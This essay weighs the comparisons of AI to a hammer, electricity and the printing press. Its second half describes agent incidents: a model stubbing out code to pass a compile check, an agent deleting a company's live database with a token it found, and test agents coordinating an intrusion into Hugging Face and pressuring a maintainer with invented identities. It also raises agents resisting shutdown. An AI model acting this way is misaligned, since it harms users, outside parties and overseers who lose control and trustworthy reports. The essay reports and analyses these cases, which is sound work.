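# AI compared to a tool, to electricity and to the printing press

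## The comparisons and how they reassure

People who want to calm fears about artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to a hammer, a calculator, electricity or the printing press. They present the hammer as a tool that does nothing until someone picks it up and then hits only what that person aims at. The calculator is their example of a machine that took over a prized skill and gives answers anyone can check. Electricity is their example of a deadly force that engineers made safe and brought into every home, and the printing press is their example of an upheaval that alarmed the authorities of its day and that most people now consider progress.

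Comparing AI to a tool likens it to an object a person holds, such as a hammer or a calculator. The comparisons to electricity and the printing press draw on the history of technologies that changed whole societies over decades or centuries. A listener can accept either kind of comparison and doubt the other.

Two groups that agree on little else use these comparisons. Industry figures who expect great benefits from AI use them to play down its dangers but not its benefits. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that people should think of GPT-4, then the company's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature", according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*. Critics who regard talk of machine minds as hype use them to play down both. *It's just a tool* (2026), in the newsletter Complex Machinery,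 predicts that generative AI, which produces text and images, will be remembered as a humble tool and a fad.

The two groups can use identical wording. A month before Altman's testimony, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had also called AI "a tool, not a creature", in an essay that Longreads excerpted as *There Is No A.I* (2023). Lanier did not mean this to be reassuring, and added that people could still design and run the technology badly enough to cause their own extinction. He thought that mythologizing it made such failures more likely.

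The reassurance has since become part of national politics. During an on-stage phone call in September 2026, President Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, rejected AI "doomerism", the expectation that AI will end in catastrophe (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*).

### How a likeness becomes a conclusion

A comparison can simply illustrate a point. It reassures only when the listener draws a conclusion from it, and philosophers have a standard description of that step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form as follows, where the source is the familiar thing and the target is the thing under discussion:

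1. The source is similar to the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target also has that feature, or one like it.

The conclusion of an analogy never follows with certainty. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) describes how people match the parts that play the same role in both cases, then carry over whatever else depends on those parts in the familiar case. They still have to check this candidate inference against the facts about the less familiar case.

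Electricity makes a good test case. The actor and director Ben Affleck offered a version of the argument in January 2026 when, as the Charles Koch Foundation's *What we are reading* relates, he compared AI to electricity, which caused fear and disruption and then improved human life. Set out in two columns, in the manner of the philosopher Mary Hesse, the inference about safety looks like this:

| | Electricity (source) | AI (target) |
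|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | useful in almost every trade | useful in almost every trade |
| Known likeness | spread through the whole economy | spreading through the whole economy |
| Known likeness | dangerous and frightening at first | dangerous and frightening now |
| Inferred likeness | became safe | will become safe |

Hesse called the likenesses across each row horizontal relations and the links within a column vertical relations. The rows make the table persuasive, but whether the argument is any good depends on the left-hand column and on why electricity became safe, which the table does not explain. Usefulness, wide adoption and public fear did not make it safe. Adding more rows of the same kind would not strengthen the argument. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among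 line segments. Yet the fact that swans of one color gather in groups is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

Paul Bartha, another philosopher, sets two conditions for an argument by analogy. The known likenesses must be clearly connected to the further feature in the source, and there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. Suppose that electricity became safe because of insulation, fuses, wiring codes and inspectors, and because current obeys stable physical laws, so that a fuse that works today will work tomorrow. The inference that AI will become safe too then holds only if AI has a counterpart to each of these: something that cuts a system off in time, rules that someone enforces, and behavior regular enough for engineers to design around. If a critical item is missing, the inference fails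 however many other likenesses there are. If nobody knows whether one is missing, the conclusion is unsupported.

Physics has examples of both outcomes. An analogy with flowing fluid helped scientists build the theory of heat conduction, but they later discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. On Hesse's account, this made the analogy unacceptable, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. Benjamin Franklin's analogy fared better. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, noted that pointed metal attracts the fluid, and asked whether it would also attract lightning. He then wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Franklin took the likeness as a reason to run a test, while people who try to calm fears about AI by comparing it to electricity tend to present the likeness as if it had already been tested.

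Few speakers show that their comparison meets Bartha's conditions. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, in *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of how electricity changed military power, report that a January 2020 search for the exact phrase "AI is the new electricity" returned about 37,000 hits. They thought the comparison useful but complained that people invoke it without seriously examining it.

Jensen Huang's comparison to cars is one exception. In an interview in the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'* (2026), he said society would adapt to AI as it had to cars, for which it built sidewalks and crosswalks and adopted a new norm that children should not play in the street. This is a better argument than the bare precedent because Huang names a mechanism that a listener can look for in the case of AI. It is also less comforting, because people had to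 demand the crosswalks, pay for them and paint them. Huang also said that AI needs some regulation and safety standards.

### Three claims in "just a tool"

People use the phrase "just a tool" to make three different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The comparison to a tool describes AI as having no aims of its own. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made this claim in a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) used as a title, *Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values*. The claim is an old one. The Strategy Unit's *We've Been Here Before* (2026) recounts how the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about automatic machines in the middle of the last century, and how Arthur Samuel of IBM answered that "a machine is not a genie" and that only what people put into it comes out. Samuel may well have been right, but Wiener had already granted this point. In a 1949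 draft, he worried that machines would do what people asked of them instead of what people ought to have asked.

Another claim is that people should build AI as a tool, or at least treat it as one. Lanier made this demand when he called thinking of AI as a tool the most "pragmatic" position, and Altman's sentence is partly a demand too. A demand is not true or false in the way a description is, so one judges it by whether people can comply and what happens when they do. This demand also presupposes that AI, unlike a hammer, could become something other than a tool.

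The last is a forecast that AI will turn out as earlier technologies did. Doug Hughes, who runs the education software company Codio, told IT Brew (2026) that AI is "just a tool", perhaps a power tool, then added that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, is a long way off. That second claim is a prediction about research, and facts about power tools are irrelevant to it.

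Speakers easily slide from one claim to another, often without noticing. The description is usually the easiest to defend, so a speaker can defend it and leave the listener to infer the forecast. But going from "it has no aims" to "there is nothing to fear" assumes that only things with aims do serious harm, which is false, since asbestos has no aims and does serious harm. The demand can still be reasonable if the description is false, because someone who believed that AI systems were acquiring aims of their own would have even more reason to insist on keeping them tools.

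Some programmers have come to resent the phrase "just a tool". The designer Frank Elavsky, in *Stop saying that AI is just a tool* (2025), objects to the idea that only the use of a tool matters. The blogger Brett Codes, in *AI is not "just a tool"* (2026), thinks that people say it either to trivialize something complicated or to excuse their use of dangerous products. His most useful point is that the model a programmer rents belongs to a company that can retire it or raise its price. The user therefore doesn't always control the tool, although AI can still be described as one.

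### Five questions to ask of each comparison

The same five questions can be put to every comparison, and to AI itself:

1. Who sets the aim?
2. Who chooses the steps?
3. Can anyone foresee the result?
4. Can people stop it and undo what it did?
5. Who answers for harm?

The five questions are easy to answer for a hammer. The carpenter sets the aim, chooses where to strike, sees the nail go in, can stop in mid-swing and pays for a broken window. Anyone who calls AI a hammer therefore assumes answers to all five without asking the questions. Electricity and the printing press are harder because the answers change with scale. Anyone can switch off a lamp, but no single person could have stopped electrification. A printer who regretted a pamphlet could stop the press but could not get back the copies already sold.

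A language model, the basis of today's chatbots, is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can act, see the result and choose its next action without anyone asking each time. Agency is the capacity to pursue aims by choosing actions. Controllability is how far people can direct, limit and stop a system and undo what it did.

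Philosophers dispute whether agency requires consciousness or a will. John Searle distinguished behavior, which anyone can observe, from action, which requires an agent with a will. Kajava and Sawhney (2023), in *Language of algorithms*, point out that on his view, people who speak of machines "performing actions" attribute to them an agency they lack. Searle may be right, and if so, the description in "just a tool" would be accurate. But that would tell us much less about whether people can control the machines, since a wildfire has no will either and can still be hard to control. The five questions are useful partly because one can answer most of them without first deciding what a will is. A record of what a system did and what its user asked for will often show who chose the steps.

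### What a chosen comparison leaves out

People compare AI to many things besides tools and electricity. In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review from the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI from expert, political and public debate. He sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has, and noted what each tends to bring to policymakers' attention. "Tool" and "the new electricity" are on the list, but the calculator and the printing press don't have entries of their own.

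Under "tool", Maas lists the absence of any special relation toward AI, since a tool is not a subject, along with questions of reliability and engineering. The entry for "the new electricity", which also covers fire and the internal combustion engine, is broader and only partly reassuring. It lists use across all sectors, increasing returns to scale and effects on industry, but also inequality and the changing value of capital relative to labor.

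Neither entry mentions stopping the system. Maas addresses that topic under other terms. For "autonomous system" he lists possible independence from meaningful human control, and gaps in accountability. For "agent" he lists responses to goals and incentives, harmful interactions among many agents, and the problems that arise when one party acts on another's behalf. Judged by the five questions, "tool" and "electricity" draw attention away from who chooses the steps and who can intervene, while "agent" and "autonomous system" draw attention to both. This is why Maas warns that emphasizing one metaphor hides the fact that several are always available, each with different implications for what regulators should do.

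The choice of comparison can also affect what people build. Maas describes how Soviet campaigns attacked cybernetics in the early 1950s and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected any likeness between man and machine. As a result, Soviet scientists came to see computers as "tools to think with" and not as thinking machines. Researchers turned to managing large, complex systems, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognize the label "AI" until 1987.

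Maas does not want people to give up analogies. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* notes his concession that courts and regulators probably have to compare AI with earlier technologies. He also holds that a metaphor cannot, in a sense, be wrong, only more or less suited to a purpose. This seems right for a metaphor that only directs attention, but a comparison used to predict something can be wrong, because the prediction can fail. Maas himself says that an analogy can mislead by missing a key trait of the technology. He advises asking which features a metaphor highlights, which it hides, and what other metaphor would have fitted the same features.

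### Precedents that turned out well

People today are glad to have the hammer, the calculator, electricity and the printing press, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. In *False Parallels*, a conference paper from the University of Luxembourg, the historian Finola Finn (2025) argues that speakers frequently use historical analogies to make adopting AI seem normal, by suggesting that it has all happened before. Her examples include OpenAI's chief technology officer and the president of Microsoft, who she says used such analogies both to minimize the disruption and to present technological change as inevitable. She finds many of the parallels reductive and misleading, though she notes that other people draw on history to argue for caution and more regulation. Her published abstract gives examples but no count, so "frequently" rests on her judgment.

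A speaker who cites a favorable precedent chose it after learning how it ended. The speaker could find a success story whether nine in ten technologies that were once new, useful and frightening became safe or only one in ten did, so the listener can't infer the proportion from the story. Asbestos was useful and cheap, and builders used it widely, but nobody cites it to calm fears about AI. Maas mentions, however, that analogies with asbestos and with genetically modified organisms strongly influenced the early debates about nanotechnology.

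People worried about AI also choose their precedents, and someone who hears only about nuclear weapons gets as partial a view as someone who hears only about electricity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that nuclear models appear dominant in proposals about AI governance, especially those concerned with global catastrophe and international security. It also notes the objection that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) also uses nuclear technology as its precedent for risk, but concedes that AI spreads far more easily than anything that depends on rare materials.

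People can make these comparisons in good faith, because they tend to choose analogies that look similar on the surface. Gentner describes an experiment in which people who had seen popular films such as *Jurassic Park* had to invent a persuasive analogy for a new situation. Every situation matched one from a film in its underlying structure, but only some resembled it on the surface. When the surface resemblance was strong, 70 percent of participants used the film, compared with 30 percent when it was weak. A chatbot, like a calculator, takes a typed question and returns an answer, so people will think of the comparison whether or not the two work alike inside. According to Gentner, people who know a field well get better at recalling cases that share an underlying structure.

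That is one reason to take Finn's advice to her fellow historians. She asks them to engage with the popular analogies rather than dismiss them out of hand, and to offer more clearly defined comparisons that bring out bias and the concentration of power as well as the possible benefits. We can't infer from a single success how often similar cases end well, but a historian who knows the case can explain why it ended well, how long that took and who suffered in the meantime.

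## What an AI agent does between instruction and result

How much an AI agent resembles a hammer depends on what happens after someone gives it a task. An agent can work through a whole task without asking anyone, but people can step in at several points, and whether they do matters a great deal.

### The loop

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to find out why the website charges some customers twice. The work then goes like this:

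1. The owner types the aim. Someone, usually the owner or the agent's developer, has already settled which files, programs and passwords the agent can use.
2. The model writes a plan, for example to read the payment code and then the recent sales records.
3. The model writes a request to run a program, such as a search through the code.
4. The software around the model, often called the harness, runs the program and returns the output to the model as text.
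5. The model processes this output and writes its next request. If the search found nothing, that may be a request to open the sales records.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model writes that it has finished, the run hits a limit on time or computing power, or somebody ends it.

The model produces only text, and nothing happens in the shop until the harness carries out a request, so step 4 is the natural place for a check. A developer can have the harness ask the owner for approval before every action, or only before risky ones such as refunds and deletions. A second model can give approval instead, or the harness can run every request immediately without approval.

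The owner's instruction leaves much undecided, such as whether the agent may change the payment code, write to a customer or delete a duplicate order. Unless the permissions or the harness prevent these actions, the agent does whatever the model writes at step 5. An owner who approves each action helps choose the steps, but one who approves only the aim learns about them afterwards from the log, if at all.

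Approving an agent's actions takes time, but much of its appeal is that it works while its user does something else. As an agent runs faster and for longer, people can approve less of its work in advance.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the programmer Jarred Sumner (2026) describes in unusual detail a large job that went well. Bun is a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner had written it in the programming language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. That meant translating 535,496 lines of code, which he estimates would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year.

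Sumner has an interest in the story because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5. The developer Simon Willison (2026) independently checked part of the story. He found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. This confirms that the company ships the new version, but it doesn't show how much of the work the agents did.

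Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate each pattern in the old language into the new one. The model wrote the results into a guide, which he read. He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. One instance of the model translated a file, two others looked for faults in the translation, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing instances had instructions to assume the code was wrong, and they didn't see the first instance's reasoning.

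Sumner ran about 50 workflows of this kind over 11 days, with up to 64 instances working at a time. At the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, too many for anyone to approve one by one. He read samples of the output instead, and when he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions that produced it rather than correcting the code by hand.

He had to do this several times. About two minutes into the first full run, instances sharing the same files began to undo one another's work, so he changed the instructions to forbid the commands responsible. Later he asked for every part of the program to compile, meaning the computer would accept it as valid code. The model replaced functions that would not compile with empty placeholders, which met the request but defeated its purpose. This is a small example of the problem that worried Wiener. A new rule for the reviewing instances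 ended the practice within hours. Written instructions were not enough to stop the tests from overloading the computer, so Sumner imposed technical limits on memory and processing. The computer still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

The last check was a test suite, written before the rewrite, that makes more than a million checks of how Bun behaves. When every test passed on all six types of computer, Sumner confirmed that the tests had really run, tried the program himself and made the new code the main version. He did not yet consider it ready for release. The tests missed at least 19 new faults, which the team has since fixed. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices.

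Few jobs suit an agent as well as this one did, because Bun already had a working original to compare with, an enormous set of tests and a saved history that its owner could use to restore earlier code. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days watching the work.

### The deletion at PocketOS

An agent doing a much smaller job caused far more trouble in spring 2026. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding program Cursor with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. The startup's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in PC Gamer, said the agent was doing "a routine task in our staging environment", a copy of the system used for testing. When it ran into a mismatch in login credentials, it deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it, using a single command that took nine seconds.

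Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, has published its own account. In it, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token, a kind of stored password, on the user's machine and sent it with the command. Railway's system handled the request as it would have handled the same command from a person or an ordinary program, because it had no way to detect that no person had chosen to delete anything.

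Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer got all its data back. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway also broadened its policy of holding deleted data for 48 hours before erasing it, which gives people time to notice a mistake.

Headlines about the case focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, its reply included the sentence "I guessed instead of verifying." Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* warns against taking this as understanding, since a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far. The reply is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. Railway's record of the command is much better evidence of the action itself.

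PocketOS was an ordinary company using a popular product, and nobody had removed safeguards for an experiment. This makes the case more relevant to most users than the two larger incidents of that summer, which both began in tests of hacking ability.

### The UK institute's 122 test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what new models can do. In July 2026 it gave agents a security challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data, and ran it 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, all in 10 of the 122 runs.

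Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. These numbers can't serve as failure rates because the actions weren't independent. Most were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and notes that an earlier one had left online.

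In the most serious episode, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse, because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do. It did not instruct the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agents treated the episode, which involved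 a real maintainer, as a fictional part of the test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a given flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these may have no solution. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but on July 8 one of them left a request for help where others could read it.

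OpenAI let outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, examine what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that by July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. Among 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part.

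The agents had already worked out a shortcut to the flags. A published paper about ExploitGym led them to expect that the automatic scorer would reject any flag obtained that way, so they attacked Hugging Face's systems to look for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Models of this kind write out reasoning before they act, and investigators could read it. Many agents' reasoning described the attack as outside their task, and they went ahead. In one case that OpenAI relates, an agent's reasoning objected to harming real infrastructure, and the agent paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued, treating the message as authorization. Some agents declined to take part. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't."

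Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts.

OpenAI ran these tests with reduced safeguards, and a research model that it never meant to release was responsible for most of the attack. Its programs for monitoring the models' written reasoning were not running. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the public ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. This is good evidence that the software around an agent changes what it does, although the measurement is OpenAI's own.

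The METR figures are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not query the main model, and had to leave much of the reading to AI programs that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also chose the dates they could study and could remove confidential details. The investigators accepted free computing credits but no payment, and they say they mentioned every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

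The Decoder reports that METR has also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. These incidents show that the problem recurs, but not how common it is, because nobody has counted the runs that went as planned.

### The five questions asked of an agent

People set the starting aim in all four cases. Sumner wanted a translation, PocketOS wanted a routine task done, and AISI and OpenAI wanted to see which challenges their agents could solve. None of them asked for a deletion or an attack. The agents set the intermediate aims, and at OpenAI they also set aims for one another. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that sent hundreds of assignments to others. Whether these count as aims in the full sense is a question for philosophy, but the assignments affected what the other agents did next.

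The models chose most of the steps. People had more say over the overall plan. In the Bun project, Sumner set the order of the stages, the number of reviewers and the rules they enforced. Within a stage, he mostly learned about the agents' changes after they had made them. At PocketOS, the important step happened while no one was watching.

Sumner did not expect the rewrite to work when he started, and no one would have guessed that a test of hacking ability would end in a pointless search for a scoring rule. The general kind of trouble was easier to predict. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed these and other signs and failed to act on them. AISI admits that it did not revisit an old judgment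 about internet access quickly enough as the models improved.

People stopped the agents once they noticed what the agents were doing, which is the best evidence in the record for those who call AI a tool. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert on July 28. Hugging Face cut off the attackers by July 13, then rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials, all before it knew whose agents they were. OpenAI began stopping its test runs on July 19 and later quarantined the main model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26, and the company said the delay had come at significant cost.

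The pause shows that a leading developer can halt its own work when it decides to. It is weaker evidence that people can stop an agent in time, because it came after the damage. People were slow to notice what the agents were doing. The agent behavior that AISI discovered on July 28 had begun on July 25. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack of July 11 to 13 until July 20, and in the meantime they had broken into more of OpenAI's own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when the company asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials, it learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI now says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That judgment was made in hindsight, but it suggests that the delay was partly a choice.

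At PocketOS, even perfect monitoring would have been too slow, since no one can read a warning and step in within nine seconds. Limiting what the token allowed, or asking for confirmation, could have prevented the deletion. Railway could still undo it, which rescued the company. But not every action can be undone. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents copied private test data into a public dataset, and deleting that dataset would not retrieve any copies other people had made.

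People and companies answered for the harm in every case. Sumner's team repaired the faults in Bun, and Railway restored a database that its own system had allowed an agent to delete. AISI conceded that its choices had partly enabled the behavior and worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left there. OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". Hugging Face, which had launched none of the agents, had to rebuild its systems, and it reported the intrusion to the police before anyone could tell it whose agents they were.

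## The hammer and the claim that tools have no aims

Anyone who calls AI a hammer assumes that it does nothing until someone uses it, follows the user's aims and direction, and stops when the user does. In *The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse*, Crul (2023) notes that people also expect tools never to trick anyone and to work the same way from one year to the next. His paragraph on the passivity of tools ends with a note that it "was co-authored by a human".

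These expectations belong to the instrumental view, which holds that a technology is a neutral means and that its good or bad effects come from the people who use it. Crul traces the idea to Aristotle, who thought that a tree grows by a principle within itself, while a table gets its form and purpose from the carpenter. Proponents of the instrumental view can accept that AI is dangerous, but they insist that the danger comes from human beings.

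Crul finds the view that tools have no aims too simple for systems that learn and adapt, but he doubts that people can do without it in daily life. Hospital managers choosing software to look for disease in scans must decide what they want it to do and which uses to rule out. They can decide both without a theory of machine minds.

### The case for the hammer

Two of the three witnesses at the Senate hearing of May 2023 called AI a tool. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* shows that Altman used the phrase "a tool, not a creature" while answering a question about jobs. Senator Richard Blumenthal had just quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and had suggested that Altman might have been thinking of employment. Altman replied that people have a great deal of control over how they use GPT-4, and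 that it is good at tasks, not jobs.

Sam Altman also told the senators that social media was the wrong model for thinking about AI, because AI was a tool people use to produce content more efficiently (Tech Brew, 2023). When reporters asked him after the hearing how soon AI could become self-aware, he said it was important to keep calling AI a tool because people are so tempted to anthropomorphize it (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*).

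Christina Montgomery of IBM also described AI as just a tool. She told the senators that tools can serve different purposes, so Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

"Tool" was a nearly accurate description of GPT-4 in May 2023. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton, both at the University of Michigan, say that a language model on its own can act only in response to prompts. But the remaining witness at the hearing, the scientist Gary Marcus, was already telling the senators about AutoGPT, a program with direct access to the internet, the ability to write source code and more power to automate tasks. It was an early attempt at what people now call an agent.

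The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a broader claim a few weeks later. In *AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that people own and control AI as they do any other technology. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that AI has no wants or goals because it is not alive, and "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will." He was not belittling AI, which he has also said may be the most powerful technology ever invented.

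In AIwire's *'AI Will Save the World' Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that animals compete because billions of years of evolution prepared them for the struggle to survive, and AI has no such history. This argument works well against films in which a robot becomes conscious and starts to hate people. Nobody should expect software to have inherited an animal's fear of death or its urge to dominate rivals.

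Chai and Railton draw a less comforting conclusion from the same fact. Evolution also gave humans their pro-social capacities and emotions, and AI systems did not inherit those either. A system without an evolutionary past therefore lacks one source of aggression and one source of restraint, and we can't predict from its history alone how it will behave.

Andreessen also assumes, without defending it, that an AI that wants nothing will not pursue a harmful course. The chess program AlphaZero is not alive and may want nothing, yet it reached championship level by playing against itself, and it beats opponents with moves that no person suggested. Similarly, an agent does not need to fear death to resist being turned off. Chai and Railton warn that agents may form plans to protect themselves from human intervention because an agent that has been switched off cannot finish its task.

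Sarkar, a researcher in human-computer interaction, also prefers "tool", but because he wants the right people to get the credit. By December 2022, Google Scholar listed more than 2,250 papers with the phrase "human-AI collaboration". In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, Sarkar (2023) objects that the phrase credits the machine for work that people did. With ordinary software, programmers get paid and credited for making Photoshop, and artists for what they make with it. Almost every AI system also depends on people who label examples, such as offensive messages or photographs of faces. Sarkar cites a Time magazine investigation that found that ChatGPT's filters for toxic content relied on Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour. The work left many of them with lasting mental health problems.

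This is a strong case against "collaborator" but a weaker one for "tool", because by Sarkar's own account the familiar arrangement of toolmaker and tool user leaves out the labellers. Unlike a chisel, an AI system contains the judgments of thousands of badly paid strangers. Someone who wanted to be fair to those workers could name them, whatever they called the software. Who deserves credit for a system's abilities is also a separate question from who chooses its steps, since an agent whose abilities all come from human labour may still delete a database that no human told it to delete.

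In *AI is not an agent – AI is a tool*, Margaryan (2025), who studies digital work at Copenhagen Business School and Oxford, answers a remark that the historian Yuval Noah Harari made on American television. She sets out three ways of describing AI, as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool, and defends the last. In her view, an agent acts with forethought and intention, and monitors and reflects on its own conduct. She says that machines cannot currently do this. She also thinks that describing machines as agents takes agency away from human beings, or hands it to whoever designs and controls the machines.

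In much of the essay, Margaryan demands that AI remain firmly under human control and serve human purposes, but her title is a description, and it is open to question. An AI agent can write a plan, run a search, find nothing and change the plan. Whether this counts as forethought depends on whether forethought requires a mind, and Margaryan settles that question by definition.

### Harari's knife and Clark's hammer

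Harari repeated his view at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026. He said that a person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to commit murder, but AI is a knife "that can decide by itself." The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026) reports that he also argued that if thinking means putting words in order, AI can already think better than many people, and "if they can think, they are agents."

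The argument doesn't work, because a chatbot can only put words in order. However well it writes, it can't delete a file without a harness to carry out its requests. Harari's claim that AI can learn and change by itself also needs qualifying. Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle, researchers at the University of Warwick, note that the models of 2025 couldn't learn continually, and infer in *Agents without Agency* that there would be little point in praising or blaming these models. But Chai and Railton describe newer methods that let a system adapt while it works, so this limit may not last.

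Harari's image of the knife also misplaces the decision, because a knife that chooses between making lunch and committing murder is choosing its own final aim. In the cases in the previous section, people set the starting aim and the agents chose steps that nobody had asked for. A closer image would be a knife that someone tells to make a salad and then leaves alone in a kitchen to choose what to cut. Someone would need to watch that knife even if it could not wish anyone harm.

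In 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a hammer factory in which a hammer comes off the line one day and says, "I am a hammer, how interesting!" According to The Decoder, he was talking about situational awareness, which roughly means that a model can produce accurate statements about what it is and what is happening to it. Clark said that such abilities appear when developers make models large enough, without anyone deliberately building them in. He thinks the technology is closer to something people grow than to something they make, which would place it with the tree in Aristotle's distinction.

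Clark's (2025) argument in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* does not rely on the talking hammer being conscious. He recalls that members of his audience asked whether it mattered to his argument that AI systems might be truly self-aware. He answered that it did not matter at all. He is frightened because he sees situational awareness as a symptom of something complicated inside the system that its makers can neither fully explain nor predict. Someone who is certain that machines have no inner life can still accept this, because it is a claim about what the makers can foresee.

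Clark's argument would have been clearer without the hammer. A model trained on vast amounts of text about AI could write "I am a language model, how interesting" without being self-aware, so the sentence is poor evidence of an inner life. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test would be much better evidence for what Clark fears, because developers would then have reason to doubt their test results, whether or not the model experiences anything. Clark also works for a company that sells these systems, which has some interest in making them sound remarkable but little in telling customers they are frightening.

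### Having a will and choosing steps

The two sides often address different questions because they mean different things by agency. Altman was answering a question about self-awareness, Andreessen was writing about what living things want, and Margaryan requires intention and self-reflection. All three deny that AI has a will or a conscious mind. Clark and the Michigan researchers mainly ask whether a system selects its own actions to reach a goal. Harari moves between the two meanings, since he begins with a knife that makes decisions and soon asks whether countries will recognize AIs as legal persons.

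Computer scientists have long called some programs agents without claiming that they have minds. Timaite and Castelle recount how, in a well-known 1995 article, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings called a program a "weak" agent if it operates without direct human intervention, responds to its surroundings, takes initiative and interacts with other agents. They reserved "strong" agency for systems with humanlike mental states.

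Chai and Railton give a more detailed account, treating agency as a profile of seven capacities, each a matter of degree. They leave consciousness and emotion off the list and discuss them separately. The right-hand column below applies the list to the agents that Jarred Sumner used to translate Bun.

| Capacity | What it means | In the agents that rewrote Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | registers its surroundings, its own state and its options | took in the old code, the guide and reports of errors as text |
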